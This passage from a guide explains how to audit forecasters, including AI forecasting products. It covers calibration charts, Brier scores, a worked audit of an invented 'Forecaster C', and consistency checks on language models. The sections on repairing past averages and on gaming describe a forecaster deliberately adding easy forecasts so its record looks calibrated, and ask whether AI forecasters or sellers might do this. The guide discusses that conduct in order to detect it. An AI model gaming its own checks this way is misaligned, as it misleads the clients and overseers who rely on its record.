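| Missing high-stakes forecasts | Assuming that the chart covers the whole record | Add up the counts and read the missing rows |
| Repaired averages | Assuming that a good final average means steady accuracy | Split each group by date |

Forecasters can also pad a record with easy questions, which affects the overall score as well as the chart.

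### Errors that cancel across subjects

B gave 70% to 40 events, and 28 of them happened. Suppose half of those questions were about foreign affairs and half about economics:

| Subject | B's forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign affairs | 70% | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Economics | 70% | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Both | 70% | 28 of 40 (70%) |

B's chart has a point exactly on the diagonal, but its forecasts were 20 points too high on foreign affairs and 20 too low on economics. A client who asks only about foreign affairs would get overconfident forecasts. With B's forecasts still in column G and the subjects in column H, =AVERAGEIFS(F:F,G:G,0.7,H:H,"Economics") gives how often B's 70% forecasts on economics came true.

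If events in the two subjects were equally likely, luck would produce a difference this large only about 1.4% of the time. That is good evidence of a real difference if the auditor had planned to compare these subjects. But an auditor who split the record in ten unrelated ways would have about a 13% chance of finding at least one difference this striking by luck, so it makes sense to choose the subjects in advance and confirm any surprise on new forecasts. If the difference is real, the client can read B's 70% as 50% for foreign affairs and 90% for economics, which would have improved B's Brier score from 0.180 to 0.164.

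The usual formulas don't reveal this problem. Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the standard ways of splitting a Brier score suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Forecasting tournaments, however, mix elections, wars and epidemics.

AI developers have begun to check calibration within each subject, a practice they call multicalibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to estimates of whether a model's answers are reliable. It also groups answers by features of the model's written reasoning, which can reveal errors that an overall calibration check misses. The method works only if the developer has past cases that resemble the new ones.

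There is some evidence that AI forecasters' calibration varies by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several models without giving them access to news. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on geopolitics and politics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger calibration errors on entertainment and technology. The paper's calibration measures don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, so we can't tell from them whether errors in one subject cancelled out errors in another.

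Breakdowns by subject can mislead too, because they can leave very few questions in each group. In Nel's results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.172 on 24 questions about elections and 0.326 on four about economics. Claude's result for science and technology, where Nel says models struggle, comes from a single question.

If a seller changes a model's prompt, overconfident forecasts from one prompt could also offset underconfident forecasts from another, making the combined record look better calibrated than either set alone. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially when they gave high probabilities. But when researchers prompted two Claude Sonnet models to write their forecasts as a story, the models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. An auditor should therefore split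 the record by model version and prompt as well as by subject.

### Convenient groups

Wide groups hide errors because forecasts that are too high offset forecasts that are too low. Foster and Hart prove that combining groups can never worsen a calibration score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.020 with Nel's ten groups. Combining the same 300 forecasts into two groups, below and above 50%, reduces the error to 0.009. With a single group it would be 0.0015, because the average forecast was 44% and 40% of the events happened.

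Part of this improvement is legitimate. Luck adds to the measured calibration error, and adds more when the groups are small. It probably accounts for about 0.007 of Claude's error with ten groups and 0.0015 with two. Without luck, the error would still fall from about 0.013 with ten groups to 0.0075 with two, even though no forecast had changed.

An analyst with a short record may have a good reason to use wide groups, so using them doesn't prove an attempt to mislead. The auditor can ask when the seller chose the boundaries and then redraw the chart with different ones. Grouping doesn't affect the Brier score of the individual forecasts.

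### Missing high-stakes forecasts

Suppose B also gave each of five banks a 2% chance of failing, and two of them failed. A seller might leave these forecasts off the chart because five are too few for a reliable point. Leaving out small groups is a reasonable rule for drawing charts, but here it would hide the forecasts that mattered most to the client.

Five forecasts are enough to cause concern in this case. If 2% had been right and the failures were unrelated, the chance of two or more would have been only about 0.4%. A banking crisis could cause several failures at once, so the true chance might be higher. The problem is hard to see in the overall Brier score, which worsens only from 0.180 to 0.190 when these five questions are added. The auditor should check that the counts on the chart add up to the number of settled questions, then read the missing rows one by one.

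Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem with money managers, who can trade derivatives to look good for a long time while hiding a risk of very large losses. A forecaster that underestimates rare disasters can likewise look good until one happens.

### Repairing past averages

Suppose a forecaster has given 70% to 40 events and only 25 happened, three fewer than the 28 expected. To raise the average, it then gives 70% to ten more events that are almost certain to happen. All ten happen, so 35 of the 50 events have now happened, which is exactly 70%. The calibration chart looks perfect, even though the ten added forecasts were much too low.

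Splitting the group by date reveals the repair, because 62.5% of the earlier events happened and 100% of the later ones did. The Brier score also reveals it, because each of the ten forecasts adds a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.0001 for an honest 99%. A rival who gave 99% on the same questions would score much better.

Other ways of repairing calibration are honest. Foster and Hart (2022) show in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can replace each forecast it plans to give with the share of events that happened when it planned that same forecast before. C's 95% forecasts would gradually move towards 70%, and in the long run its Brier score would improve by at least its calibration error. C would still use its knowledge of which events are more likely, whereas the coin-tossing method uses no such knowledge.

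AI developers also adjust forecasts openly. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a program, trained on human forecasts, that recalibrates a language model's forecasts. Its developers warn that it may inherit a bias towards politics and economics, the subjects that forecasting sites favour. If a product includes a program like this, its good calibration may come mostly from the adjustment and be weak evidence of the model's own knowledge.

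Clients need to know about such adjustments even when they improve the forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were badly calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

### Gaming and accident

There seems to be no published case of an AI forecaster or its seller deliberately gaming a calibration check. A language model that answers each question separately has no record of its past errors, so it can't offset them in later forecasts unless the builder supplies that record or adjusts the forecasts afterwards. There is better evidence that a forecaster could pass by accident because its errors cancel, since researchers have found that calibration varies with the subject and the prompt. But this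 evidence doesn't show how often that happens in commercial products.

Foster and Hart argue that calibration is easy enough to achieve that nobody should be surprised to find it in human forecasters, though they don't suggest that superforecasters or election forecasters consciously balance new errors against old ones. They add that it might be interesting to check whether these forecasters' new errors tend to offset their past ones. An auditor can run the same check on an AI by comparing the earlier and later errors in each group. One reversal could be luck, but repeated reversals across several groups would be a reason to ask whether anything is adjusting the forecasts.

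An auditor can correct a misleading chart without proving that the seller meant to mislead. It is still worth asking the seller when it chose the groups, why any forecasts are missing and whether it adjusts the probabilities. If the seller provides the missing forecasts and written rules that predate the outcomes, an accident is more likely than deliberate gaming. A refusal doesn't prove gaming, but the client shouldn't then count the chart as evidence in the product's favour.

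## A complete audit, worked through with numbers

Suppose the company behind Forecaster C advertises that it was "94% accurate" on 500 settled forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.052 and a Brier Index of 77%. All three figures are correct. An overseer at a firm that may buy the product has to decide what staff can use it for. C's index is higher than the 70.6% that Kučinskas and colleagues reported for superforecasters on ForecastBench, but that alone doesn't show that C forecasts better than superforecasters.

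### The file

The overseer asks for every row, with dates, full wording and sources. Each forecast predates its outcome, and an existing customer who received the forecasts by email confirms a sample of the dates. The question numbers run to 517, so 17 rows are missing. The seller supplies them on request. Of these questions, 14 are still open and three were rightly annulled because they became unworkable. The overseer settles 20 random rows again from public sources and gets the same outcomes.

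Sixteen of those 20 rows are questions about whether a named company will replace its chief executive within a month. The whole file has 400 questions that follow this template. C gave each a 1% chance, and four of the events happened. The other 100 are the open questions about ports, mergers and ministers, to which C gave 5% or 95%. None ran for more than four months.

### The advertised figures

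Only 44 of the 500 events happened, so someone who answered no every time would have been right 456 times (91%). C was right 472 times (94%). CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, points out in its guide to checking forecasts that an accurate forecast can be worthless, such as one of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

The next step is the skill score. Always forecasting the overall base rate of 8.8% would have scored 0.080, so C's 0.052 is an improvement of 36%. Most of that improvement comes from the mix of questions. If Forecaster A had answered the same 500 questions, giving 40% to the open ones and 1% to the rest, its skill score would have been 30%, even though it can't tell one open question from another.

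Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, explain this false skill with an imaginary planet that has two islands, where no forecast can do better than each island's long-run average. Suppose the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. Forecasting those percentages earns a skill score of 46% against the planet's overall rate of 50%. Hamill had become suspicious of such results after a related measure made some five-day wind forecasts in his earlier work look better than experience suggested.

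Their remedy is to compare each kind of question with its own base rate. If column H of the spreadsheet labels each question "open" or "routine", this formula gives the Brier score for the open questions: `=SUMPRODUCT((H2:H501="open")*(E2:E501-F2:F501)^2)/COUNTIF(H2:H501,"open")`.

| | All 500 | 100 open questions | 400 routine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 44 (8.8%) | 40 (40%) | 4 (1%) |
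| C's hit rate | 94% | 76% | 99% |
| Hit rate of always answering no | 91% | 60% | 99% |
| C's Brier score | 0.052 | 0.2185 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.0099 |
| C's skill score | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| C's Brier Index | 77% | 53% | 90% |

Hamill and Juras suggest two ways to combine the groups into one figure. Adding up the squared errors across both groups, for C and for the base rates, gives C a skill score of 8%. Averaging the two groups' skill scores, weighted by the number of questions in each, gives 2%. Since the results differ so much, reporting the groups separately is clearer.

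Recognising a near-certainty sometimes takes skill, as the seller could point out, so the overseer separated the questions by their template and not by C's own probabilities. But here anyone could have got the 1% from how often companies changed chief executive in the past, and C didn't identify which companies were at greater risk.

A forecaster can do better than this on rare events, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. Before a papal election with 100 candidates, one forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

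Routine questions also make competing products look alike. If Forecaster B had answered all 500 questions, also giving the routine ones a 1% probability, its index would have been 79%, compared with 77% for C. On the open questions alone, B's index is 57.6% and C's is 53.3%.

### The stated probabilities

The overseer now groups the forecasts by the probability C gave:

| C's forecast | Questions | Events expected | Events that happened |
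|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 28 |

The 5% and 95% forecasts are overconfident by far more than luck could explain. The overseer could have suspected this before separating the questions, because if C's probabilities had been right, its expected Brier score on the full record would have been 0.017, a third of the actual score. The 1% forecasts look right, but even 400 of them are too few to be sure. If the true chance were 2%, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing four or fewer events.

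On the open questions, C's Brier score is 0.0215 better than the base rate's, but the standard error of that gap is 0.039, so C's skill score of 9% could easily be luck. There is much stronger evidence that C can separate likely events from unlikely ones. The events it rated likely happened 50 percentage points more often than those it rated unlikely, with a standard error of about 10 points.

### The verdict

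The overseer's note to the firm might read:

> Staff may use Forecaster C to decide which risks to look at first. On 100 open questions, events it rated likely happened 70% of the time, and events it rated unlikely happened 20% of the time. Staff should not use its percentages as they stand, because the real chance is probably between 56% and 84% when C's forecast is 95%, and between 10% and 30% when its forecast is 5%. We will test a correction on the next 100 open questions. Until then, C's forecasts should not settle any decision that would change if its 95% were really 70%, or its 5% really 20%. The advertised accuracy depends mostly on routine questions about chief executives, on which C did no better than past averages. We have no evidence about questions that run for longer than four months. This approval ends if the seller changes the system.

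### What acting on 95% costs

An importer can book a ship before a port reopens. Booking early saves $10,000 if the port reopens in time and loses $90,000 if it doesn't, so it makes sense only if the chance of the port reopening in time is above 90%.

| | If the chance is 95% | If the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from reopening | $9,500 | $7,000 |
| Average loss from staying closed | $4,500 | $27,000 |
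| Average result per booking | $5,000 profit | $20,000 loss |

An importer who made a booking like this on each of C's 40 forecasts of 95% would expect to make $200,000. With 28 successes and 12 failures, the importer would actually lose $800,000. An importer who read C's 95% as 70%, or even as 84%, the top of the range in the verdict, would have made none of these bookings.

If the importer instead stood to gain or lose $50,000 on each of the same 40 bookings, they would make $800,000 in total, because 70% is above the 50% needed to break even. But the importer would have expected $1.8 million, and might already have spent the extra $1 million.

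### Checks that need no outcomes

The firm also wants forecasts for 2040, which nobody can score yet. An overseer can still check whether they contradict one another. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 55%, at least one number must be wrong, whatever happens.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests language models with ten rules of this kind. The table applies four of them to an invented question about a trade treaty. It also includes a rule about complete lists, which is used in a similar study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026).

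| Questions to ask separately | What must be true of the answers |
|---|---|
| Will the countries sign a treaty by 2040? Will they fail to sign one by 2040? | They add up to 100% |
| Will they sign by 2035? By 2040? | The first is no higher than the second |
| Will they first sign before 2035, between 2035 and 2040, or not by then? | All three add up to 100% |
| Will the opposition win the next election (40%)? If it wins, will they sign (20%)? Will both happen? | The last answer is 8% (40% of 20%) |
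| If the opposition loses, will they sign (10%)? Will they sign at all? | The last answer is 14% (8% plus 60% of 10%) |

Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. It should then accept 60 cents as a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if that candidate wins. A trader could sell it both contracts for $1.20 in total, pay out at most $1, and gain at least 20 cents whoever won. The researchers counted a pair of forecasts as a failure if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed on more than half of the pairs.

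### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that had since settled. In the table, 1 means the two match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| What they compared with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news reports |
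|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| One event, another if the first happens, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The simplest check, on opposites, was therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy, while a check on conditional questions did much better. The last row shows that all ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The researchers accept that part of the link between the checks and accuracy exists because better models tend to do better at most things. They also tested only a small number of models, all now old.

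Newer research finds a closer match between consistency and accuracy in one narrow area. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38% to a small rise, and 82% to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78%. Ranking the models by consistency gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But a large difference in consistency can mean a very small difference in accuracy. The least consistent model was about 100 times worse on consistency than the most consistent one, while the Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

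The best current models may pass the easy checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on invented problems with known answers, such as judging a claim from several sources' track records. Their probabilities for a complete list of possibilities nearly always added up to about 100%. The failures came when a model had to reach the same probability by two routes, as in the last row of the treaty table. Even there, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each gave two answers that were within two percentage points of each other on average.

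Real forecasting questions seem to be harder to answer consistently. Yuan and colleagues tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, an older model, which searched the web separately for each question. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points above or below 100%. The searches may have turned up different evidence, but a client would still have received contradictory advice.

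Consistency checks may be more useful for finding doubtful forecasts than for ranking products. Within each of Potash's seven models, the answers that contradicted each other most also tended to be the least accurate, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The check doesn't show which of the conflicting answers is wrong. The direct answer was wrong more often for some models, and the answer calculated from the parts was wrong more often for others. An overseer who finds a contradiction should therefore ask a person to look at the question again rather than pick one of the numbers.

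### Consistent and still wrong

C could pass the check on opposites perfectly. If it gives a merger a 95% chance and no merger a 5% chance, the two add up to 100%, even though such mergers happen only 70% of the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always says 50% also passes several of the checks. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a forecaster that is certain every stock price will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts never contradict each other.

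Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate either. Yuan and colleagues describe a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts contradict each other, because anyone who wins by at least five points also wins by at least one. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate.

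Experiments in correcting contradictions had mixed results too. Paleka and colleagues built a program that corrected a model's contradictions, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tried one method that removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which trained a second model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts, removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9%. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only about 3%. Consistency seems to help much more when it comes from weighing the evidence again than when it comes from adjusting the numbers.

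There is little evidence on long-range questions. Andrews and Sarkar found that answers about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead were three to four times as inconsistent as answers about the next day, but forecasting a stock's return is very different from forecasting a treaty. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that settle by the end of 2028, which may eventually show whether consistent forecasters do better over several years. For now, passing a check is only a weak reason to trust a long-range forecast, though failing one is a good reason to distrust it.

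### Running the checks

The overseer should ask each question in a new session, as different employees would. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 of their questions about a stock to one model together, the contradictions almost disappeared. It also helps to leave out personal remarks. Adding "my gut says the probability is around 70%" to the request made the same model much less consistent, and even mentioning the user's morning coffee had some effect.

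Some disagreement between a model's answers is random variation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked every question twice to allow for this. They tested how Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, classified passages. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its opposite differed from 100% by 6 points on average, about five times what random variation would produce. When it judged three labels separately and exactly one applied, its probabilities added up to 114% on average. A model can therefore be well calibrated on questions worded one way and still contradict itself when someone words them differently.

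A reasonable test for the firm would use 20 long-range questions, asking each one as written, as its opposite, and with an earlier deadline. The overseer can ask each version three times and average the answers before comparing versions. The overseer can also ask the seller whether its software makes related answers agree, for example by subtracting the answer to a question from 100% to get the answer to its opposite. If it does, passing that check is no evidence about the forecaster.

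### What to require in advance

The overseer had to work out most of this after the seller had chosen the questions and published the scores. It is much easier to put the conditions in the contract:

- **Complete records.** The seller sends every forecast on the day it makes it, and a monthly file that includes open, skipped and annulled questions.
- **Separate scores.** The seller reports routine and open questions separately, each against its own base rate, and also breaks the results down by subject and time span. CAWCR advises keeping enough cases in each group to give trustworthy results.
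- **More than one measure.** In their review of pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues recommend at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score. They would use the hit rate only as a sanity check.
- **A baseline chosen beforehand.** The client records a market price, or a cheap chatbot's answer, when each forecast arrives.
- **Notice of every new version.** The seller names the model behind each forecast and runs the old and new versions side by side before switching. On about 1,500 Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, worse than the 0.183 of the older Opus 4.1, and luck is an unlikely explanation.
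- **Unadjusted probabilities.** The seller discloses any changes it makes for display. Australia's weather bureau, for example, raises the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30% across most of the tropics in summer whenever the chance of rain is above 34%, according to Loveday and colleagues. That puts a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast.
- **Permission to test.** The client may ask repeated and reworded questions, and may publish the results.

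Before the first forecast arrives, the client should also write down which decisions the forecasts will inform, the probability at which each decision would change, and how many settled questions it will wait for. Otherwise it may be tempted to end the audit as soon as the results look good, or to judge the product by whichever threshold is convenient.

### What to hand over

The audit of C, up to the verdict, takes a spreadsheet and perhaps a day's work, most of it spent reading questions and checking outcomes. Software is better for repetitive parts, such as sending hundreds of paired questions to a forecaster in separate sessions. It can also draw a reliability diagram without anyone choosing the groups. For larger sets of related questions, the program that Andrews and Sarkar used finds the worst contradiction among all the answers at once, which would be hopeless by hand.

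A client with many different decisions to make could also ask for a Murphy diagram. Loveday and colleagues recommend this chart, which shows how well each forecaster performs at every decision threshold. It would show that C's exaggeration hurts its performance at thresholds between 5% and 20% and between 70% and 95%.

A statistician is worth paying when the answer depends on a judgment that software can't make. The main case is a record in which many outcomes depend on the same event, so that 100 questions may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Loveday and colleagues had this problem because thunderstorms affect neighbouring places and days together. They estimated the effect of luck by resampling whole blocks of the data instead of single forecasts, and choosing the size of such blocks takes judgment. A statistician can also compare products that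 answered different questions, and build a correction for a forecaster that uses many more probabilities than C's three.

The overseer should still choose the questions, the baseline and the thresholds, because those choices depend on the firm's work. It also helps to give the specialist the raw file rather than the seller's summary, which would have hidden the problem in C's case.
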